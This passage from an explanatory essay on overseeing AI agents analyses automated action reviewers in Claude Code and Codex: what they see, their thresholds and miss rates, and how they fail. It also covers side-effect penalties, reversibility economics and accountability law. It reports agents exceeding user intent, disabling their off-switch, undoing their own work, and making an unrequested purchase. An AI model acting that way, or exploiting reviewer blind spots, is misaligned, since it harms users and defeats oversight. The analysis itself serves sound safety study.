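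Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the agent currently fails. Let *L* be the amount that better results on those tasks would add to the overall average, and let *D* be the average size of the change in score, up or down, on tasks that the agent currently handles well. In the worst case every one of those changes is a loss, so

gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*.

The first gate requires the estimate of *L* to reach a threshold τ, and the second requires the estimate of *D* to stay at or below a limit δ. Because a test set gives only estimates, the rule also requires a positive margin after allowing for the possible error ε in each one:

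Δ = τ − ε<sub>L</sub> − (1 − *Z* + ε<sub>Z</sub>) × (δ + ε<sub>D</sub>) > 0.

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, with τ set at 0.05 and δ at 0.03. With perfect measurement, any change that passes both gates raises the average score by at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.026. If the estimates of *L* and *D* could each be off by 0.01 and the failure rate by 0.02, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.82 × 0.04, or about 0.007. If the estimate of *L* could be off by 0.02, the result would be negative and the rule would reject the change, however good it was. A larger test set would reduce these errors and might allow the change to pass.

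Cai and colleagues prove a calculable upper bound on the probability of adopting a change whose true gain is below Δ. Over a series of updates, the guaranteed gains add up. The proof assumes a fixed scoring method and test tasks that represent what users will ask for. The evaluator also has to refresh the comparison data after each update, because the updated agent will fail and succeed at different tasks. The guarantee shrinks as users' tasks change.

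The rule becomes less useful as the agent improves. For an agent that fails 5% of its tasks, with δ and the combined measurement error both at 0.03, the rule cannot approve further improvements once the average score reaches about 0.94, because the remaining gains are too small to cover the losses it allows for. Cai and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that uses evidence about each candidate's own losses, but it can still require more testing as the gains to be detected get smaller.

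Testing can be combined with human approval. Cai and colleagues describe an earlier system, MOSS, that tests each change on failures from real use, prompts the user to approve it, and can return to the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

### How coding products treat learned memory

Users approve what an agent has learned in advance with Gemini CLI and edit it afterwards with Claude Code, while GitHub Copilot checks it before each use. These policies catch different errors. Suppose an agent notes that a project's tests need version 12 of a database. If the note is wrong, a user who has to approve it can reject it immediately, but may have forgotten it by the time the project moves to version 13. A check before use should catch the upgrade, because the version number is in the code. It would not help with a note that the client prefers short error messages, because nothing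 in the code would confirm or contradict it. Writing first and editing later is the quickest policy, and it catches the errors the user happens to notice.

None of these checks measures whether a lesson improves later work. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent can draw an overgeneralised lesson from a successful task, and that a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. A task's result is therefore a poor guide to the value of the lesson it produced. They recommend comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy on new tasks, under the same conditions. A laboratory can do this, but few users would run every task twice to evaluate one line of memory. A product could combine the policies by checking facts against the code and asking the user about preferences.

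### How auto mode reviews actions

An agent can delete a database in a second, so judging a single action by its outcome may come too late to prevent harm. Supporters of this position instead test an automated reviewer on examples of safe and dangerous actions, and let it take over from the human reviewer if it does well enough. Claude Code's *auto mode* works this way. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

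Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the feature as first launched. Actions that only read or search files run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second pass reasons through the case before deciding.

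The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed and past actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

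More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletions of cloud storage, searches through stored credentials for ones the agent could use, and changes to shared systems. The classifier can allow many of these actions if the user has clearly asked for them, but Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's documentation says that rules users write to deny actions apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks.

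When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. At launch, a session running without a user present stopped instead.

Auto mode also suspends broad standing permissions until the user switches to another mode. For example, a user may have allowed every command that starts with "python" to avoid being asked about a harmless script. But a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so this permission would let almost any action bypass the classifier. Narrow permissions, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

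In Anthropic's tests of the launch version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A similar problem arises when the claims handler ticks "treat similar claims the same way".

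### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious at 7 out of 10 or above, a range that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

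The difference is large, and Anthropic found a gap at every severity level, but the two groups may not be comparable. Users could still choose their mode in May and June, and Anthropic advises reviewing actions manually on high-stakes production systems. If users followed this advice, the manual sessions included more work where an agent can do serious damage. But auto mode sessions may run longer and involve more actions, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode. Anthropic does not report adjusting for either difference or say how many sessions were in each group.

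The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag harmless sessions. For example, each mode might have 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes caused the same amount of harm. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out. Counting harmful sessions as a share of all sessions would avoid this problem, and randomly assigning users to a mode would solve most of the others.

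Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence than the flagged sessions that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than people do, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The flagged sessions come from real work, but they add only modest support.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run local commands but cannot freely use the internet. When Codex asks permission to go further, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found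 a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal work. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of convenience. It does not measure whether the approvals were right, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To test safety, they relied mainly on invented cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. This looks better than auto mode's result at launch, but the two companies used different tests, and Anthropic's 52 examples came from real sessions.

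According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool results and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier and could find out where a job number came from, but it is more exposed to misleading text. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it if the policy does not let users make that decision. Anthropic says OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

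OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about the default. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its user guide, still recommended starting with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users had to turn on Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

### Learning what a user would approve

Auto mode and Auto-review follow a written policy, but software can also learn from a user's own decisions. Past approvals are then the stored cases, and a permission is the candidate rule. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy* that Codex proposes standing permissions after observing which commands a user approves. These permissions depend on a command's opening words, so they cannot distinguish adding a test file from adding a configuration file for a live system. Vaughan prefers Hedwig, which describes each change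 by 13 features and can learn to trust one kind of change while still asking about another.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that predicts whether a user would share a piece of personal data with a tool, such as a birth date with a travel service. They asked 205 people to make such decisions in invented scenarios. A language model then predicted each person's other decisions from a few examples and from the choices of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. Without any history for the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier queries raised that by 10.8 points. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but relying only on these left a substantial share of requests undecided, which an assistant could pass to the user.

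An accuracy of 85% means about one wrong decision in seven, and some mistakes are more serious than others. If the assistant withholds a birth date, the user has to type it in, but once a stranger has read a medical record, nobody can undo that. The researchers also measured accuracy against participants' own choices, and noted that participants often shared too much or too little. An assistant could therefore score 100% by reproducing those mistakes. If it learned from the approvals of someone who had stopped reading the prompts, its rules would reflect that person's inattention.

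### When results mislead

Share prices showed within days whether each of the forecasting system's predictions was right, whatever the prediction was. Many decision-support systems lack this advantage. An insurer that refuses a claim, for example, rarely learns whether the leak was genuine. If its customers appealed as rarely as the health-insurance customers in KFF's figures, 480 refusals a year would lead to one or two appeals, and a system that learned from complaints would treat almost all the refusals as correct.

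Even complete feedback takes time to reveal rare harm. After 120 claims without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 2.5%, or 12 a year. The insurer could get better feedback by fully investigating a random 5% of the claims that the rule would refuse. That is only 24 claims a year, which is enough to reveal a terrible rule but probably not a somewhat unfair one.

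A biased rule can also score well in tests. If the insurer tests its denial rule against past decisions, the rule will agree with the handlers 97% of the time, even if they were biased. The two-gate rule does not remove this problem, because it guarantees only what the score measures. It also uses averages, which creates a second problem. With a limit of 0.03, a change could turn 30 of every 1,000 previously successful cases into complete failures and still pass the second gate. The formula treats 30 scattered errors the same as 30 errors that all fall on customers who cannot afford a plumber. An insurer could apply the gates separately to each group of customers, but it would need to know each customer's group and have enough cases from the smaller groups. Somebody would also have to decide which groups to compare, because test results cannot determine that.

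The reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews. At launch, auto mode used one Claude model to check another, and OpenAI describes its reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer, but doesn't help if both models mistake a live database for a test copy. In adversarial testing, both companies found that their reviewers approved some dangerous actions.

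Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions, and each of two reviewers misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four actions get past both. If they miss the same 20, all 20 do. An organisation that wants to rely on automated review therefore needs to know which actions each reviewer misses, as well as how many. A person who misses many dangerous actions may still be worth asking about the few kinds that the automated reviewer reliably gets wrong.

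## The case for preferring actions that can be undone

Human approvers and automated reviewers both let some bad actions through. These actions do less harm if someone can undo them afterwards. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* applies this argument to agents that send email and edit documents through APIs, the interfaces that let one program operate another. An organisation that can hold back or reverse what its agents do has less need for a monitor that catches every mistake in time.

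Economists have studied a more general version of the argument since the 1970s. A decision-maker who keeps choices open can pick among them after learning more. An action that keeps choices open can therefore be worth more than its immediate payoff, and the difference is called its *option value*.

### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved

The theory behind preferring reversible actions goes back to two 1974 papers, one by the economist Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. A typical problem is whether to develop wild land when nobody can restore it afterwards and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it.

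Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the proof for two periods. The owner either develops the land now or leaves it alone and decides again in the second period, after learning what each use is worth. Let *D* be the second-period benefit of development and *P* the benefit of preservation. An owner who waits and then picks the better use can expect E[max(*D*, *P*)], where E means the average over everything that might happen. An owner who ignores the chance to learn, and simply picks the use with the better average, can expect only max(E[*D*], E[*P*]). The option value is the difference:

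option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]) ≥ 0.

The value of being able to choose a use later is never negative, because picking the better use in each case does at least as well on average as picking one use in advance. The proof does not assume that the owner dislikes risk.

Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, shows how much irreversibility raises the benefit needed to justify development. Suppose developing a forest brings a benefit *B* today, but with probability *p* it will turn out next year to cause a loss *L*. If the owner could restore the forest, any positive *B* would justify developing it now. If the owner cannot, *B* has to exceed *pL*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate. With a 30% chance of losing 50 and an interest rate of 5%, the threshold is about 14. An owner who would gain 10 today should therefore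 wait, even if development next year looks profitable on average.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 results depend on three conditions: the future benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the decision-maker may learn more before choosing again. The choice must also be all-or-nothing, or the benefits must rise in proportion to the amount developed. Under these conditions, the prospect of learning never strengthens the case for committing now, which is called the *irreversibility effect*. Committing now can still be right if the immediate benefit is large enough. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect also holds for most gradual choices, and that the real exceptions probably matter little in practice.

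People seem to follow the principle, at least in the laboratory. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will commit less today. This evidence of how people choose cannot show how much they gain by choosing that way.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose the invented insurer is thinking of replacing its claims handlers with an automatic system. Once the handlers have left, the company cannot get their experience back, so the decision is practically permanent. There is a 60% chance that the system works well and gains the company 100 (in thousands of dollars) and a 40% chance that it works badly and loses 120. Adopting it at once is worth

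0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

The insurer could instead run the system alongside the handlers for three months. This trial costs 10 and reveals whether the system works, and the insurer adopts it only if it does. The trial is worth

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

The trial is better by 38 because it costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 48. A manager who compared only the immediate costs, 10 for the trial and none for adoption, might choose the worse option.

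Adopting at once is better if waiting is expensive. The supplier might offer most of its discount only to companies that sign this month, so a working system adopted after the trial gains the insurer just 20. The trial is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2, which is less than the value of adopting at once. With the other figures unchanged, the trial is better only if the delayed gain is more than about 37.

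The insurer also has to learn something from the trial. A trial that gave the wrong answer one time in five, whichever kind of system it was testing, would be worth 28.4, which is still more than 12. If the trial gave no information, the insurer would have spent 10 and would still face the same gamble. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise notes that delaying a public project gains nothing if the delay cannot reduce the uncertainty. A three-month trial in spring, for example, would reveal very little about how the system handles burst pipes in a hard frost.

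Economists use two measures that are easy to confuse. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes the *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, and the option value of the investment theorists Dixit and Pindyck as the net value of waiting. In the first version of the example, the quasi-option value is 48 and the net value of waiting is 38. In the second version, the information is still worth 12 to an insurer that has decided to wait, because without it the insurer would not adopt the system at all. But the net value of waiting is zero, because adopting at once is better. A trial is therefore not justified merely because it would teach the insurer something useful.

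There are few estimates of how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The theory shows that option value exists when certain conditions hold, but an organisation has to estimate its size in each case.

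### Building the preference into a learning agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If its designers leave something out of the reward, the agent has no incentive to protect it. For example, a factory robot rewarded only for speed may break expensive equipment as it works. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that the designers can correct the reward afterwards, but this does not repair the equipment.

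A designer could forbid irreversible actions, but then the robot could not make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*.

Here *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world away from a comparison state, called the *baseline*, and β sets how much this matters. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, but will break eggs when the reward for an omelette is large.

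A simple choice for *d* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, which considers every state the agent might want to reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

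The sum runs over all states *x* in *S*, where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). Suppose the agent could reach all ten states from the baseline. If it pushes a box sideways, it can still reach eight, so the penalty is 0.2. If it pushes the box into a corner, it can reach only five, so the penalty is 0.5. In a test of this kind, agents with the simple penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a longer route and pushed it sideways.

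Turner and colleagues measure the loss in terms of goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*).

*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is usually the sum of the *Q* values for doing nothing. If the agent could collect 10 and 6 for two extra goals by doing nothing, but 4 and 7 by acting, the two changes add up to a penalty of 6 + 1 = 7, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent's reward for acting falls by 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29.

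The extra goals don't have to resemble anything the designers want. In one experiment, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues attribute this to overlap between goals, since an agent that wrecks a machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one its designers forgot. They interpret λ loosely as the designer's doubt about whether the reward is right. But in their tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and the agent could then no longer pursue the extra goals.

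Relative reachability penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it avoids being switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with one common baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. However, the broader penalty also discourages improvements people would welcome.

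### The choice of baseline

Both penalties depend on the baseline, and each of the obvious candidates fails in its own way.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It blocks changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It cancels its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It can overlook delayed harm |

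Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the first failure in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to another square. When the starting state is the baseline, losing the dish counts as damage even though the customer was supposed to eat it. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt.

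The second failure is called *offsetting*. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a lasting departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A claims system with the same flaw might earn credit for paying a valid claim and then look for a reason to recover the money.

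The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for each action only once, so the agent has no reason to undo its work. But if the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the penalty misses the breakage, because the vase is still whole when that action is assessed and the agent has taken another action by the time it breaks. Simulating what would happen next with and without each action fixes this. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent that compared only the next step failed their off-switch test, because the effect of disabling the switch appeared later.

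Even this fix works only if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering at any point, it would crash. With that crash as the baseline, spilling coffee in the car does not count as damage. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody has to define the right default for each kind of task.

The experiments used small grid worlds, where a program can work out every possible future. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical in anything much more complex. The experiments are good evidence of how a badly chosen penalty can go wrong, but weak evidence that a well-chosen one would control an agent in a hospital or an insurance company.

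*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids some of these calculations by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The method automatically adjusts the weight of the penalty, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one, to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This suits frequent, minor harms but is much less useful against a disaster that can happen only once.

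### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study that harder case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Most guarantees for learning algorithms depend on the assumption that the learner can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything. Plaut and colleagues treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product of the chances for each round. For example, an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days.

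Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. In general, any such agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable, they give an algorithm that asks in a shrinking share of rounds while its disadvantage compared with the mentor also shrinks towards zero.

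The good result depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent can apply what it has learned to similar situations. At the insurer, this would let the system reuse a handler's answer about one leaking pipe for the next, but consult the handler again about a flood. If the system misjudges which claims are similar, it makes the same error as the handler who ticked "treat similar claims the same way".

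The agent is also guaranteed only to do almost as well as its mentor, so the guarantee is of little use if the mentor has stopped reading the requests. The theory supports saving questions for unfamiliar situations with irreparable consequences, but it does not include a way to keep the mentor attentive.

### A weight, a tie-breaker or a hard rule

Written policies for AI systems also express a preference for reversible actions, which can mean a tie-breaker, a weight or a hard rule. Suppose an agent can finish a task with an irreversible action worth 60 or a reversible one worth 50. A tie-breaker applies only when the two are worth about the same, so the agent takes the irreversible action. A weight might deduct 15 from the irreversible action, so the agent takes the reversible one, but it would still take the irreversible action if that were worth 70. A hard rule forbids the irreversible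 action without approval, whatever it is worth.

A weight makes sense when someone can estimate how bad a mistake would be. If the estimates already include option value, as the 50 and the 12 do in the insurer's example, a further penalty on irreversible actions counts that value twice. A hard rule makes more sense when one mistake could be ruinous, or when the only estimate comes from the agent whose judgment is in doubt. But a hard rule works only if the organisation can tell in advance which actions are irreversible, which is often difficult.

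The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats reversibility roughly as one factor to be weighed against others. It lists the reversibility of a harm among the things Claude should consider when deciding whether to help with a request. For long tasks without a person present, it recommends making choices clear and reversible so that the work can continue. It also recommends special caution before potentially destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, directed models to favour easily reversible approaches to limit side effects. It did not specify how much reversibility should count against other benefits and, like the constitution, left much to the model's judgment.

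An earlier OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the underlying problem with a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. According to the paper, the company that built the model could have prevented this by making it more reliable, the company that deployed it by requiring approval for purchases, and the user by refusing to let it spend money. A rule about purchases would have worked better here than a general preference for reversible actions, because the agent could have believed that the ticket was refundable.

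### Three tiers of action

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends something closer to a hard rule. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides an agent's actions into three tiers:

- *Autonomous*: low-risk, reversible actions, which the agent takes without asking.
- *Notify*: medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is kept informed.
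- *Approve*: high-risk or irreversible actions, which wait for a person's explicit approval.

Software outside the agent enforces the tiers before an action can run, so the agent cannot grant itself an exception. Under the guidance, a request that nobody answers should go to a second reviewer or trigger a safe default.

The last tier requires human approval if an action is high-risk or irreversible. A transfer of a million dollars between two of a company's own accounts may be easy to reverse, but it still needs approval because the risk is high. An email thanking a customer cannot be undone once sent, so the guidance, read strictly, would require a person to approve it too. An organisation that followed the guidance to the letter could generate many approval requests for harmless actions, which tiering is supposed to prevent.

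A second document, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a baseline that lets agents read freely but requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. An agent could therefore need approval to correct a typing error in a stored file under this baseline but not under the first document. A company that uses both needs to decide which one applies.

The second document also warns against letting a language model make the final decision on an action's risk if the model reads the same untrusted material as the request, because hostile text could cause it to mark a dangerous action as safe. It recommends fixed rules instead. It allows standing permissions for routine work, but only for a specific command, type of input or resource, not for every future action of one type. For riskier actions, it either rules out standing permissions or requires a person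 to renew them regularly.

miclchen proposes a more useful middle tier, in which software turns an action that would be hard to undo into one that has not happened yet. Emails become drafts, calendar invitations become tentative, and messages wait in a queue. In an invented example, a recruiting agent drafts eight replies to candidates, proposes three interviews, updates five records and writes one message to a manager. A person reviews these 17 items together, while a request to delete a candidate's file waits for separate approval. miclchen guesses that the batch would take three to five minutes to review and represent about an hour of the agent's work, but offers no measurements.

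Holding actions back for review creates its own problems. An agent that treats a held email as sent may send a second one that refers to the first, which the recipient has never seen. If the reviewer later rejects the first email, everything the agent did that depends on it has to change too. Telling the agent which actions are still pending helps, but it then has to plan for both approval and rejection. An urgent message may also be useless by the time someone approves it.

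### Harm from waiting

Waiting can also be irreversible, though much of this reasoning treats it as the safe choice. The OECD chapter uses global warming as an example. A government that spends money on cutting emissions cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, but warming continues while the government waits for better evidence. A decision tree should include both the loss from acting and the loss from waiting.

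Holding an insurance claim can also cause harm, since a damaged roof may go on leaking until the insurer releases the money. Software that classifies "hold" as reversible because an employee can change the status back doesn't account for this damage. The penalties for learning agents had the same weakness on the winding road, where doing nothing meant a crash.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Taken literally, a ban on irreversible losses would rule out every option, including delay. The preference for reversible actions is useful only if it concerns losses that are serious and hard to make up for, and if people apply it to inaction as well as action.

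*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, says that delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to make a better-informed choice later, or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. A handler who holds a claim because the plumber's report is due on Thursday meets the first condition. If the handler hasn't asked anyone for anything, neither condition is met, and the customer waits longer for a decision that the delay cannot improve.

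### Harm from many small steps

A series of steps can be irreversible even when each step is reversible. Suppose the insurer skips the trial and moves 5% of its claims to the automatic system every month. In any one month, the managers could easily move those claims back to the handlers. After 20 months the system handles everything, the experienced handlers have found other jobs, and the company has made the permanent decision without comparing it with the alternatives. Reviewing each step separately would not have prevented this. The insurer could limit the total, for instance by requiring a new decision before the system takes more than 30% of claims, and keep enough handlers to take the work back.

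The economics is also less clear when harm builds up gradually. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider substances such as asbestos, where the damage depends on total exposure. A society that expects to learn more about the danger has a reason to wait and cut back later only if necessary, but the more it uses now, the more it will have to cut back if the news is bad. In their model, the prospect of learning justifies using less now only when people's *prudence*, their wish to guard against future risks, is more than twice as strong as their dislike of risk. They describe such conditions as restrictive but plausible.

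Narain and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that the condition is enough to produce early caution but that caution can also be right without it. Even on their view, nobody can assume that expecting to learn more always justifies holding back when harm accumulates. An organisation would do better to track the total harm, such as the total number of days customers have spent waiting on held claims, and set a limit on it.

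### Harm from carelessness

People who know they can undo a mistake may take less care to avoid it. miclchen presents a version of this as an advantage. Users who would never let an agent send email freely may give it access to their accounts if every message waits for review, and the agent can then do more useful work. But the wider access also lets it do harm in more ways if the reviewer stops reading the drafts. If an undo feature halves the average harm from a mistake but people make three times as many mistakes, the total harm rises by half.

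How often this happens with AI agents is unknown. The risk is probably greatest where nobody is responsible for checking. For example, if a user of Claude Code's auto mode publishes a project without reading the agent's edits, the edits reach other people just as they would if they couldn't be undone. A company that adds an undo feature could check whether this is happening by recording how many mistakes its staff make before and after the change, and how many they reverse before anyone else is affected.

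## The case that a named person must answer for the decision

Supporters of the fourth position can concede that approvers miss most bad rules and still want a person to approve each one, because somebody must have the power to refuse a rule and be able to explain it later. A customer whose insurer denies a claim also needs to reach a person who can change the decision. An automatic test may catch more errors than a manager, but only the manager can hear an appeal or be fired for a bad decision.

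Suppose the insurer's manager overlooks the exception for burst water mains and approves the flawed water-damage rule. If the insurer has recorded the manager's name, the evidence for the rule and every claim denied under it, a customer who complains in September can still reach someone with authority to reopen the claim, and the insurer can tell the manager to reopen the other 119. Without those records, the customer may learn only that "the system" refused the claim.

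Supporters often add that people read more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. That claim needs separate evidence because it is about how often reviewers catch errors, and the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A German case shows what can happen when nobody has to answer for a decision. A lender refused a loan to a borrower known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that calculates how likely people are to repay. According to the judgment of the European Union's highest court in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court handling the case pointed out that such a lender could not explain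 the score either, because it did not have the information.

OQ relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

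The EU court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them if only the lender's refusal counted. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", but did not set a percentage.

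The ruling matters to any organisation that puts an employee between its software and the customer. The case involved two separate companies, but its reasoning seems to extend to one company's software and staff. If the insurer's handlers confirm nearly every denial the software recommends, the recommendation may already be the decision, whoever signs the letter. A high rate of agreement would not prove this, since handlers who investigate each claim might agree with the software because it is right. The insurer would need evidence of what handlers do before they agree.

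Article 22 covers decisions about individual people and does not require anyone to approve a rule. The manager's approval in April probably would not count as human involvement in a denial in June, because the manager has never seen that claim. The GDPR comes closest to regulating the rule itself in recital 71, an explanatory passage that calls for appropriate statistical methods and for measures against errors and discrimination. The recital also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not list among its safeguards. Even when people have a right to an answer, they may wait years for it. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, more than five years before the court's ruling.

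### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

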